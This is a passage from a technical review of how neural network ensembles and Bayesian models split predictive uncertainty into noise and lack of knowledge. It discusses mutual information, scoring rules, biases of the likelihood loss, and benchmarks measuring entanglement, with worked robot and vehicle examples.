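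In the wet-chicken experiment, after 7,500 random transitions, the data were scarcest in one corner at the start of the river, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner by the waterfall. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the waterfall's edge is harder to learn than the river's start, where the canoe just stops at the boundary. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data, which would make it highest in the corner at the river's start.

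They then used the estimates to choose new data, five points at a time for 150 rounds. The table gives each model's average log density on held-out outcomes, where higher is better. The Gaussian process in the last column is a standard Bayesian model that assumes normal noise.

| Test | Network, data chosen by epistemic part | Network, data chosen by total | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
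| Two curves | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

The split helped most on wet-chicken. It made almost no difference with the two curves, where the total and the epistemic part both rise to the right and so favour the same inputs. Depeweg and colleagues repeated each test only five times. The table shows that the epistemic part is a better guide than the total, but not how much either improves on random choice, which they did not test.

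As Depeweg and colleagues moved their method towards variational Bayes, the network used z to explain more and more of the spread, and the epistemic part vanished. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this on the same network, so the approximation causes the poor splits that variational Bayes gave.

### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than lack of knowledge. Their argument concerns binary outcomes, such as whether a door opens when a robot pushes it. Suppose the robot knows nothing about how often one door sticks, so every probability of opening from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It knows that a second door never sticks, but not whether someone has locked it. Each door has a one-half chance of opening, so the total entropy of each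 prediction is one bit.

The mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first door and 1 bit, the maximum, for the second. Wimmer and colleagues think the first door should have the higher value, because the robot has not ruled out any models of it but has ruled out all but two models of the second.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. A model that has no information should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the noise, however much there really is. Measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information avoids this only because it attributes 0.72 bits to noise in the sticking door, about which the robot has no information. In tests on images, the researchers expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as they added training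 data, but in three cases out of four it started high and fell.

Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that BALD was meant for a slightly different purpose, reducing uncertainty about the parameters. The ranking of the doors is correct for that purpose, at least for the next push, because one push settles whether the second door is locked, while one push on the first gives little information about how often it sticks. According to *Position*, the two sides have since argued about this in public.

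The disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look. The robot can never learn more than 0.69 nats from the second door, however often it pushes. It learns 0.19 nats from its first push on the first door and less from each later one, but the total passes 0.69 after seven pushes and keeps growing. Mutual information with a single outcome is therefore a good measure of how much the robot will learn from the next observation, but a poor measure of how much it has left to learn.

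### Other scoring rules

The framework of Fishkov and colleagues, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the extra penalty for using the wrong forecast, covers mutual information too. If the penalty is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurs, then mutual information is the average extra penalty for using the averaged forecast instead of the right model. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) look for better measures by changing the penalty. They use proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. They also replace the averaged forecast with the forecast of one model drawn at random from the posterior.

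With the log loss, this second change turns the epistemic term into the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of models. Hofman and colleagues define it for categorical outcomes, but the same calculation works for densities. If all models predict the same noise variance, the term equals the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance.

| Epistemic measure | State A | State B | Equal means, variances 1 and 9 |
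|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0025 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| Average pairwise divergence (nats) | 0.005 | 200 | 0.89 |

The pairwise divergence has no upper bound, so it can still rank states where the members are far apart. It also responds to disagreement about the noise. But like mutual information, it falls as the noise rises. A single member with a very small predicted variance can also make it very large.

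These measures do not resolve Wimmer and colleagues' objection. The average pairwise divergence is 0.5 nats for the sticking door and infinite for the door that may be locked. The Brier score, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, gives 0.33 and 1. The zero-one loss, which penalises only a wrong guess at the outcome, gives 0.25 and 0.5. Hofman and colleagues also propose ignoring the posterior's weights and taking the largest divergence between any two models that remain possible. The two doors then get the same value, because in both cases the possible models include a door that always opens and one that never does.

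Changing the penalty lets us ignore differences between models that don't affect a decision. If every remaining model gives the door a better than even chance of opening, epistemic uncertainty is zero under the zero-one loss, because all the models support the same guess. The log loss still counts the difference between a 60% and a 90% chance. That difference matters if the robot has to decide whether to carry a key.

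## How training confuses noise with ignorance

The usual training procedure adjusts a member's mean and variance together to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. It penalizes a poor prediction equally whether noise or the network's own error caused it. It therefore does not ensure that the variance heads output only noise or that the members represent the posterior.

### The likelihood loss

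Suppose a member predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the recorded outcome is y. The loss for that transition is the negative logarithm of the density the member gave to y. Without a constant, this is

L = (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ ln v

The first term penalises the residual, y − μ, but less heavily when the predicted variance is large. The second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Training averages L over the recorded transitions and changes the weights to reduce it. The gradients show how strongly each transition pushes on the two outputs:

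∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

The gradient for v is zero when v equals the squared residual. If several transitions share one mean and one variance, their gradients for v sum to zero when v equals their average squared residual.

### Model error reported as noise

A residual is the sum of the noise and the error in the predicted mean. Since the noise is zero on average, the average squared residual for a fixed predicted mean is the noise variance plus the squared error of that mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive this result in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* and conclude that the standard loss overstates the noise.

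Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is wrong by 0.3. The variance head then learns 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, which counts 0.09 of model error as noise. If all five members of an ensemble make the same error, they don't disagree, so the variance split gives 0.10 aleatoric and zero epistemic uncertainty. The total matches the forecast's average squared error, so checking the forecast's spread against its errors would not reveal the problem. A robot using this split to find where its model needs improvement would miss this error.

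Ensemble members can share an error because their common architecture is too small, training stopped too early, or regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned function simple) smoothed away a sharp bend. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that ensembles with too much regularisation usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

Errors that differ between members are counted twice in the total variance. If one member's prediction is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, each variance head still learns 0.10, and the disagreement between members adds 0.09, for a total of 0.19.

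Zhang and colleagues reduce the bias by estimating the noise in each recorded outcome separately and requiring these estimates to average zero. When the noise is equally large everywhere, this is equivalent to measuring the spread of the residuals around their own average instead of around zero. A constant error in the mean, such as being 0.3 too high everywhere, then no longer affects the noise estimate. But if the mean is 0.3 too high at half the states and 0.3 too low at the others, the estimate is still 0.10.

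### Memorised noise reported as disagreement

The calculation above assumes that the mean is fixed before the outcomes are observed. But training fits the mean to the same outcomes that determine the residuals. A flexible network can fit a recorded outcome exactly, which leaves a loss of ½ ln v that falls without limit as v approaches zero.

Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the loss for a single transition has no minimum at any finite mean and variance. The gradient for the predicted mean μ is zero only if μ equals the observed outcome y, and the gradient for the predicted variance v is then 1/(2v), which is never zero. Training therefore drifts towards an overfitted mean and a variance near zero. Two different outcomes from the same state and action would stop the drift, because one mean cannot match both, but continuous states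 almost never repeat exactly.

Ensemble members disagree when they memorise different noise. As an extreme case, suppose each member predicts the outcome of the nearest transition in its own bootstrap sample. Any given transition appears in about 63% of the samples, and members without it copy the next nearest one they have. If these neighbours have the same true mean, their outcomes differ only by noise. In a large ensemble, the variance of the members' predictions is then 54% of the noise variance on average. With a noise variance of 0.01, the epistemic estimate is 0.0054 and the aleatoric estimate is zero. More data do not lower the epistemic estimate, because each member still copies one noisy outcome. Members trained on identical data could disagree only at inputs between the recorded transitions.

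A lower limit on v keeps the variance from collapsing. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training without one can become unstable. But wherever the variance head reaches the limit, its output is a value the designer chose rather than an estimate of the noise. Stopping training early also prevents memorisation, but it may leave the means wrong and the predicted variances too large.

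### Why hard regions stay badly fitted

The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance v, so a large predicted variance weakens the correction of a wrong mean. Suppose residuals are about 0.01 in an easy region and 0.3 in a hard one, and the variance heads have learned the matching variances of 0.0001 and 0.09. The gradient from a transition then has magnitude 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the easy region and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 in the hard one. A transition in the hard region has 30 times less influence on the mean even though its error is 30 times larger. As the easy region improves, its variance falls further and the imbalance grows.

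Seitzer and colleagues observed this on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone learned the curve in 100,000 updates, but one trained with the likelihood loss still fit poorly after 10 million. None of the several optimisers they tried brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise. This second network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance to match the residuals. Errors above and below the line cancelled, so training did little to bend it. Once part of the curve began to fit, the variance there shrank and that part dominated training. Points in the badly fitted region then had about a hundredth of the influence they would have had under equal weighting.

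Giving less weight to high-variance transitions makes sense if the variance is noise, because a noisy outcome carries less information about the mean. It is harmful when the variance head's output includes model error, because the network then stops fitting a region it could have learned.

The same thing happened on dynamics data from ObjectSlide, a simulated one-dimensional task in which a model predicts how an object will move after an agent's action. A model trained with the likelihood loss fitted the easy transitions very closely, but it predicted high uncertainty for the rest and learned little from them. Seitzer and colleagues found that those harder transitions were the most important to model because they recorded the physical interactions.

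Their remedy is to multiply each transition's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradients, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking the factor. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1 − β)

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss. Setting β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would, while still training a variance head. With β = 0.5, the mean's gradient is the residual divided by the predicted standard deviation, so the easy and hard regions above both produce a gradient of magnitude 1.

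Seitzer and colleagues tested this loss on ObjectSlide and on Fetch-PickAndPlace, where a simulated robot arm moves an object in three dimensions. The table shows the typical prediction error (lower is better) and the average log density of the outcomes (higher is better). Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

| Training loss | ObjectSlide error | ObjectSlide log density | Fetch error | Fetch log density |
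|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, β = 0 | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error only | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |
| Student's t likelihood | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |

With β = 0.5, the error fell by two thirds on ObjectSlide and by about 40% on Fetch-PickAndPlace. The Student's t loss gave higher log densities but less accurate means. These scores do not measure whether the variance heads came closer to the true noise. For a fixed mean, β does not change the best variance at a state, so a mean that is wrong by 0.3 still produces a variance of 0.10. The weighting helps only by making such errors smaller or rarer.

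It is also unclear how carefully β must be tuned. Seitzer and colleagues found that their loss worked well across a wide range of network and training settings on both dynamics tasks, but Yi and Bessa found that ensembles were highly sensitive to the choice of β in experiments with images.

### Training the mean and the variance separately

Yi and Bessa avoid the feedback by never training the mean and the variance at the same time. Their method has three steps:

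1. Train a network to predict the mean, using squared error.
2. Keep that mean fixed and train another network to predict the squared residuals, which gives the aleatoric variance.
3. Keep that variance fixed and train a Bayesian neural network, starting from the first network's weights. Its posterior gives an improved mean and the epistemic variance.

The second and third steps can then repeat with the improved mean. Two rounds were enough on every dataset they tried. In the second step they use a Gamma likelihood, because the square of a normal residual follows a Gamma distribution whose mean is the noise variance. The usual variance gradient has v² in its denominator, so it almost vanishes when the predicted variance v is large. Using the Gamma likelihood avoids this v² term.

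Few datasets come with a known noise level, so Yi and Bessa simulated the deformation of materials and repeated each test simulation 100 times to measure the spread. The model receives a history of deformation and predicts the resulting stresses. This is a sequence prediction problem, but it doesn't involve a robot, actions or a controller.

With 50 training sequences, learning the mean and variance separately gave the epistemic estimate a calibration error of 0.135, compared with 0.176 when the same kind of Bayesian network learned them jointly. With 1,000 sequences, the errors were 0.020 and 0.022, so separate training helped most when data were scarce. Two rounds of separate training took 378 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for joint training.

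They also compared losses for the second step. With 50 sequences, the Gamma loss gave an average distance of 0.0210 between the predicted and true noise distributions, about half the 0.0426 from the β-weighted loss. With 1,000 sequences, the distances were 0.0067 and 0.0104. But this distance combines the error in the mean with the error in the noise, and the means improved too, so the noise estimates may have improved less than the distance did.

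On face photographs with several labels each, where the spread of the labels measures the noise, the same distance fell from 20.4 with joint training to 13.5. But intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time covered it only 55% of the time.

Separate training does not remove the basic bias. Yi and Bessa prove that the best variance is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean, however the two networks are trained. They consistently found smaller errors in the mean with their method, but do not prove that this must happen. In the example with an error of 0.3, the second step would still produce a variance of 0.10, and the Bayesian network in the third step would give those transitions a tenth of their proper weight. The variance network can also learn too little noise, because the residuals are close to zero if the first network memorises the outcomes. Computing the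 residuals on transitions held back from the first step would prevent this, but would leave fewer transitions for learning the mean.

### Contacts with two possible outcomes

A single normal distribution can also be the wrong shape for the noise. Suppose a gripper tries to move a block from position 0 to position 1, but half the time the block slips and stays where it was. The next position is close to 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around each. The best-fitting single normal distribution has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

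The variance split still gives the right answer here, because the noise variance is 0.25. The entropy split gives the wrong answer, because the wide normal distribution has an entropy of 0.73 nats, whereas the true two-peaked distribution has −2.49 nats.

Now suppose that whether the block slips depends entirely on where the fingers touch it, that a shift of a millimetre can change the outcome, and that the state includes this position. A network that has not learned such a sharp switch will fit the same wide distribution. The variance of 0.25 is then model error, which more data near the switch could remove. The variance head gives the same output in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a random slip from a predictable one that the model has not learned.

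One solution is to let the network output several normal distributions and a probability for each. Yi and Bessa tried this with their method on an artificial problem with two outcomes, and the network closely matched both means and the noise around each. They had set the network up for two outcomes, but a robot's designer may not know the number in advance.

*HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) uses a normalizing flow, which can learn many shapes of noise. The flow draws a random number z from a simple distribution and turns it into an outcome through an invertible function that depends on the input x. Because the function is invertible, the density of any outcome follows from the density of z and how much the function stretches or squeezes space. The flow can therefore learn from the likelihood without assuming normally distributed noise.

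They train the flow first, then a separate predictor, such as an ensemble or a Bayesian network. The variance of the flow's samples is the aleatoric estimate, and the predictor supplies the forecast and the epistemic estimate. Training the two separately prevents the noise model from weakening the gradients of the predictor's mean, which happens in joint training.

The way the design's two parts connect may be a weakness. The predictor receives both x and z. During training, HybridFlow calculates z from the recorded outcome, so x and z together determine that outcome exactly. In use, the outcome is unknown and the predictor receives only an average z. The flow can also make fitting errors, which would appear in its samples as noise.

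Van Katwyk and Bergen report better calibrated uncertainty than earlier methods on depth estimation from images, standard regression benchmarks and a model of ice sheets, but they did not test robot dynamics. For the gripper, their method's aleatoric variance would again be 0.25, so a planner would benefit from the better shape of the flow's distribution only if it used the flow's samples directly.

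### Variance heads where there are no data

The loss has no terms for states that the system has never visited, so a variance head's output there is an extrapolation. In a one-dimensional test by Yi and Bessa, the training data covered inputs from 0 to 10. Jointly trained Bayesian networks began to overestimate the noise at inputs of about 8, and the overestimate grew for inputs beyond 10. This happened with every posterior approximation method Yi and Bessa tried.

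Their own method has a milder form of the problem. On image datasets whose test conditions differed from those in training, both of its uncertainty estimates rose, although only the epistemic one should have. Training the variance network separately gives it no information about unfamiliar inputs.

Such an increase can make the total uncertainty look suitably large while distorting decisions that depend on the split. At the rarely visited state B, the epistemic variance was 0.04 and the noise variance 0.0002. If the variance heads instead predicted a noise variance of 0.04 at B, extrapolating from the noisy state A, the mutual information given by the formula for normal distributions would fall from 2.65 nats to 0.35. A robot choosing data by mutual information would then have much less reason to visit B, even though it knows little about that state.

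### Posteriors that are too narrow

Variational inference is a common way to approximate a posterior, but the approximation tends to be too narrow. The method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q, chosen to minimise the average of ln(q/posterior) over weights drawn from q. This penalises q heavily for including weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only lightly for missing weights that are plausible.

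For example, suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and q treats them as independent. The best q gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, its epistemic variance should be 3.8, but q gives 0.38. During joint training, the variance head can absorb some of the residual error that the narrow posterior does not account for, which again adds ignorance to the noise estimate.

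Fixing the noise estimate first makes this kind of inference easier. On Energy, a standard benchmark, Yi and Bessa got a typical error of 63.7 from joint training with a common variational method, and 1.37 from their three-step training with the same method. But accurate mean predictions do not guarantee a wide enough posterior. In their one-dimensional test, only the method that drew weights by random sampling predicted clear uncertainty outside the data, while the others tended to predict little.

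Another approach is to correct the aleatoric and epistemic parts after training. Heiss and colleagues use two constants to do this for ensembles of classifiers. One makes each member's predicted probabilities more or less extreme, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. The other stretches or shrinks the differences between members, which changes the epistemic part. They choose the pair that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The usual correction has a single constant, so it can only raise or lower the total uncertainty. It can't fix an ensemble whose aleatoric part is too large and whose epistemic part is too small.

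Across text classification tasks, the two constants reduced log loss by up to 15%. They also reduced by up to 20% the number of labels the model had to list to include the right one with a given reliability. A corrected ensemble of five members often did better than one of 50 with the usual correction. Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text and images, but not on dynamics models. They point to *CLEAR*, by Azizi and colleagues, as a similar method for regression.

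For a dynamics model, the equivalent would be to multiply the aleatoric variance by one constant and the epistemic variance by another. This could correct an ensemble whose disagreement is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not the example in which all members share an error of 0.3, because any multiple of zero disagreement is still zero. Some of the held-out transitions used to fit the constants would also have to come from states that are less common in the training data, because the members nearly agree in familiar states, so transitions there provide little evidence about the epistemic constant.

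## Measurements of how far the two estimates are mixed

Training can make the variance heads reflect model error, or the disagreement reflect noise, so that an estimate depends on the kind of uncertainty it should leave out. Researchers call this entanglement. They test for it by correlating the two estimates over many inputs, by varying the noise or the amount of data to see which estimate changes, or by building a problem whose true uncertainties they know.

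### Correlating the two estimates

Correlation between the two estimates is the easiest test to run because it doesn't require knowing the true uncertainties. Rank correlation is the usual choice. It is 1 if both estimates put the inputs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo studied how the two estimates interact in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on image classifiers, using the ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 datasets. Twelve of them produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy split applies to them. On ImageNet-1k, the rank correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at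 least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data hardly lowered the correlations.

Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the epistemic and aleatoric estimates capture almost the same thing. They accepted that some correlation between the two was inevitable, because ImageNet has fewer training examples of ambiguous images. To estimate how much was inevitable, they compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

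That figure may be too low to serve as a limit. The labels are a rough measure of ambiguity, and for almost all methods, even the best estimate of ambiguity had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the labels. An epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 follows the labels about as well as the estimates that are meant to follow them. Either the true correlation is well above 0.45, or the epistemic estimates partly measure aleatoric uncertainty, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

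They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimators, one that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images and one that uses the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The distance measure was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was also the only method trained on that kind and strength of corruption. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

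### Why some correlation is correct

The more noise there is, the harder a system is to learn. In the vehicle example, the unknown drift has a variance of 0.01 before any data arrive. If the noise has variance v, then after n steps

epistemic variance = 1 / (1/0.01 + n/v)

With v = 0.01, 99 steps reduce the epistemic variance to 0.0001. With v = 0.04, 99 steps leave 0.00039, nearly four times as much, and it takes 396 steps to reach 0.0001. Across many such vehicles that differ only in their noise, perfect estimates of the two uncertainties after 99 steps would have a rank correlation of 1, and a correlation test would score them as a total failure.

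Uneven data can make the true correlation between the two uncertainties negative. The robot in the earlier example often visited the noisy state A and rarely visited the quiet state B, so the noisier state had the lower epistemic variance.

The same formula complicates tests that change one thing at a time. Adding data at a fixed noise level should lower the epistemic estimate and leave a good aleatoric estimate unchanged. But raising the noise with the same amount of data should raise both estimates, so a rise in the epistemic estimate is not a fault. To change only the aleatoric uncertainty, an experimenter has to add data in proportion to the noise, as with the 396 steps above.

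One way to allow for the correct correlation is to subtract it:

excess entanglement = (correlation between the two estimates) − (correlation between the two true quantities)

A positive value means the estimates depend on each other more than they should. The last term is a problem for real datasets, which do not include the true epistemic uncertainty at each input.

### A benchmark with known answers

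Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, get around this by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and inventing the outcomes. Mucsányi is an author of this study too. They build each task as follows:

1. Choose a prior, here a probability distribution over functions, and draw one function from it to serve as the truth.
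2. Evaluate the function at the training inputs and add noise whose variance is a known function of the input.
3. Update the same prior with these training data. This gives the correct posterior for a learner who knows the prior and the noise.

The posterior in step 3 is correct apart from sampling error, because the true function was drawn from the same prior that is being updated. In a check, the true function lay inside the posterior's central 90% interval 90% of the time.

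They used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks. The noise was constant, rose smoothly in one direction, peaked in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary. The training data either covered the inputs evenly or left out the outermost fifth. They combined all these options with 13 datasets to make 312 tasks, and ran each task with ten random seeds.

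They then ran 17 methods on every task. They tuned each method on the likelihood of held-out outcomes under its total uncertainty, so the tuning did not favour a correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The average rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic ones. VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the noise. SNGP-Het is a neural network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, with a constraint that stops the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features. The ranking of methods changed little between datasets, noise patterns or priors, although methods did somewhat better when the truth came from a prior like their own.

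Ensembles are at a disadvantage in these measurements because they have few members. Wizgall and colleagues point out that a variance computed from ten random draws is so imprecise that its rank correlation with the true variance can't exceed about 0.7, even if the draws are perfect. With 128 draws the limit is about 0.97. Their ensembles had ten members because each member requires a full training run, while methods that can draw from a single trained network with little compute used 128 or more draws. The limit is even lower for ensembles of five, which are common in dynamics models.

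Rank correlation also ignores scale, so an ensemble's score would not change if its disagreement were ten times too small everywhere. This matters for safety margins, which depend on the size of the uncertainty as well as its rank.

### Two definitions of the true epistemic uncertainty

Excess entanglement depends on what counts as the true epistemic uncertainty. One candidate is the posterior variance, which measures the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data. It reflects what can be known from those data, so it is the same for every method.

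Wizgall and colleagues prefer the posterior excess risk, which also counts the method's own mistakes. Suppose the correct posterior at some input has mean m and variance s², and the method predicts p. The average squared distance between the prediction and the plausible functions is

posterior excess risk = s² + (p − m)²

For example, if the correct posterior variance is 0.01 for the ensemble whose five members all make the same error of 0.3, the posterior excess risk is 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10. The members' disagreement is zero, so it underestimates the posterior variance by 0.01 and the excess risk by 0.10.

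The squared error of the prediction against the true function can be low by luck, even when the posterior excess risk is not. Before the vehicle has taken a step, the best prediction of the drift is zero. If the drift happens to be zero, the squared error is also zero, but the posterior excess risk is still 0.01 because nobody could know the drift yet.

The table shows results for some of the methods. Dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off. The evidential methods train a single model to output numbers from which both uncertainties can be calculated with a formula.

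| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over truth, posterior variance | Excess over truth, posterior excess risk | Excess over truth, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
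| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.44 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +0.85 |

Across the benchmark, the true posterior variance and the true noise have an average correlation of 0.42. A plain ensemble's two estimates have a correlation of 0.36, so they are not too entangled when judged against this average, but they are too entangled when judged by posterior excess risk.

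The ensemble's outputs are the same in both cases, and only the number subtracted from 0.36 changes. Calculated back from the table, the true correlation for the plain ensemble is 0.43 if epistemic uncertainty means posterior variance, 0.26 if it means posterior excess risk and 0.14 if it means squared error. Posterior variance rises with the noise, as in the vehicle formula. The extra term (p − m)² depends on where the network happened to fit badly, which seems much less related to the noise, so including it weakens the true correlation.

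The better standard depends on how the estimate is used. Posterior variance suits a robot choosing where to collect data, because new transitions reduce it. When a robot relies on a prediction near an obstacle, posterior excess risk is the better standard, because a badly fitted mean is as dangerous as missing data. Every method in the benchmark tracked posterior variance more closely than posterior excess risk, as expected of estimates built from disagreement or posterior spread.

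The value of −0.07 also makes the ensemble look better than it should, because random error in either estimate weakens the correlation between them. If an ensemble's only fault were the imprecision of having ten members, its two estimates would have a correlation of very roughly 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.30. The observed correlation of 0.36 is slightly higher, so sampling error may be masking some real entanglement.

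A low excess entanglement does not by itself show that a method's estimates are accurate. A method that returned random numbers for both uncertainties would be useless, but its excess entanglement against posterior variance would be about −0.42, lower than that of any method in the table. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods ranked differently by excess entanglement than by agreement with the true values.

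In evidential methods, the two estimates may move together because these methods compute the epistemic variance by dividing the aleatoric variance by another output of the model. If that output hardly varies between inputs, the two estimates rank the inputs identically, as they did for the evidential boosted trees.

In the other case, each ensemble member outputs two "natural parameters" instead of a mean and a variance, which some researchers prefer because it can make training more stable. The member's mean is then one of these parameters multiplied by its predicted variance v. Where v is large, small differences between members in that parameter become large differences in the mean, so disagreement grows with the noise estimate. This change raised the plain ensemble's excess entanglement against posterior variance from −0.07 to +0.11.

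### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many studies that lack true values check whether the epistemic estimate is higher on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues tested this substitute by training on white wines and checking whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for held-out white wines. The score is the chance that a random red wine gets a higher estimate than a random white one.

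The task is easy because red and white wines have very different measurements. VLGP scored 0.979, SNGP-Het 0.976 and the plain ensemble 0.968, where guessing would score 0.5. The ranking of all the methods closely matched the ranking in the main benchmark. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features, but distance alone no longer distinguished them from the white wines. The ensemble now did best, with 0.666, while SNGP-Het fell to 0.547 and VLGP to 0.534.

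A robot can encounter two kinds of unfamiliar state. It may drive faster than it ever has, or it may combine a familiar speed with a familiar steering angle for the first time. A good score on a test of one kind is weak evidence of a good score on the other, and neither test measures whether the epistemic estimate is correct.

### Medical images and wildfires

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline tumours and other structures in medical images. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out, and tested the 19 valid combinations on three datasets. Several doctors had outlined the structures in each image, so the researchers could compare the aleatoric estimate with the doctors' disagreement.

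Christensen and colleagues measure entanglement by testing whether the estimate suited to a task does better at it than the other estimate. For example, the epistemic estimate should be better at spotting unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where doctors disagree. The expected estimate did better in most combinations, and ensembles had the best results overall. They caution that the measure does not directly show how far the estimates depend on each other.

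They also found a sign of mixing that doesn't rely on the measure. For methods other than ensembles, changing the aleatoric method affected how well the epistemic estimate could be used to detect unfamiliar images. This would not happen if the two parts were separate.

On unfamiliar images, where epistemic uncertainty should be high, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one in every combination that modelled both. Scaling the epistemic estimate up by a constant factor did not help, although Heiss and colleagues' fitted constants improved forecasts on other tasks.

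Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, predicted whether a fire would start the next day at a given place around the Mediterranean. The rank correlation between their estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was 0.74 with dropout, 0.77 with an ensemble and 0.91 with a variational Bayesian network. In a subset of forecasts selected by total uncertainty, the correlations were 0.38, −0.64 and −0.56, respectively. According to the table's caption, this subset excludes the most uncertain forecasts, but the row labels and the researchers' conclusion suggest that it contains only those forecasts.

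Kondylatos and colleagues take the negative values as evidence that the two estimates carry different information in difficult cases. But if they kept only the most uncertain quarter of forecasts, the selection itself lowers the correlation, because total uncertainty is the sum of the two estimates. A forecast with a low value of one estimate can get into that quarter only if it has a high value of the other. For two independent, normally distributed quantities with equal spread, keeping the quarter with the largest sums produces a correlation of −0.61. If the two quantities instead start with a correlation of 0.77, as the ensemble's estimates did, the same selection lowers it to about 0.30. Selection could therefore explain much of the drop, although under these assumptions it would not make the ensemble's correlation negative.

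Their other result is closer to a controlled test. They trained ten variational networks to predict the same fires from data that ended between one and ten days earlier. Older weather data are less informative about the day of the fire, so the aleatoric uncertainty should grow with the gap. The average aleatoric estimate did grow, while the epistemic estimate stayed about the same. According to the vehicle formula, noisier outcomes should also have increased the epistemic uncertainty somewhat. Without true values, we can't tell whether the flat epistemic estimate was correct.

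### How much applies to dynamics models

None of these four studies tested a model that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Two of the 13 datasets in the Wizgall benchmark are about robot arms, but the benchmark replaces the recorded outcomes with values from invented functions, so its results do not show how well a method would learn an arm's motion. Seitzer and colleagues and Berry and Meger did test dynamics models, but they measured prediction quality, and a model can predict well while separating the two kinds of uncertainty poorly. Yi and Bessa repeated simulations of materials 100 times, which reveals the true noise but not the true posterior.

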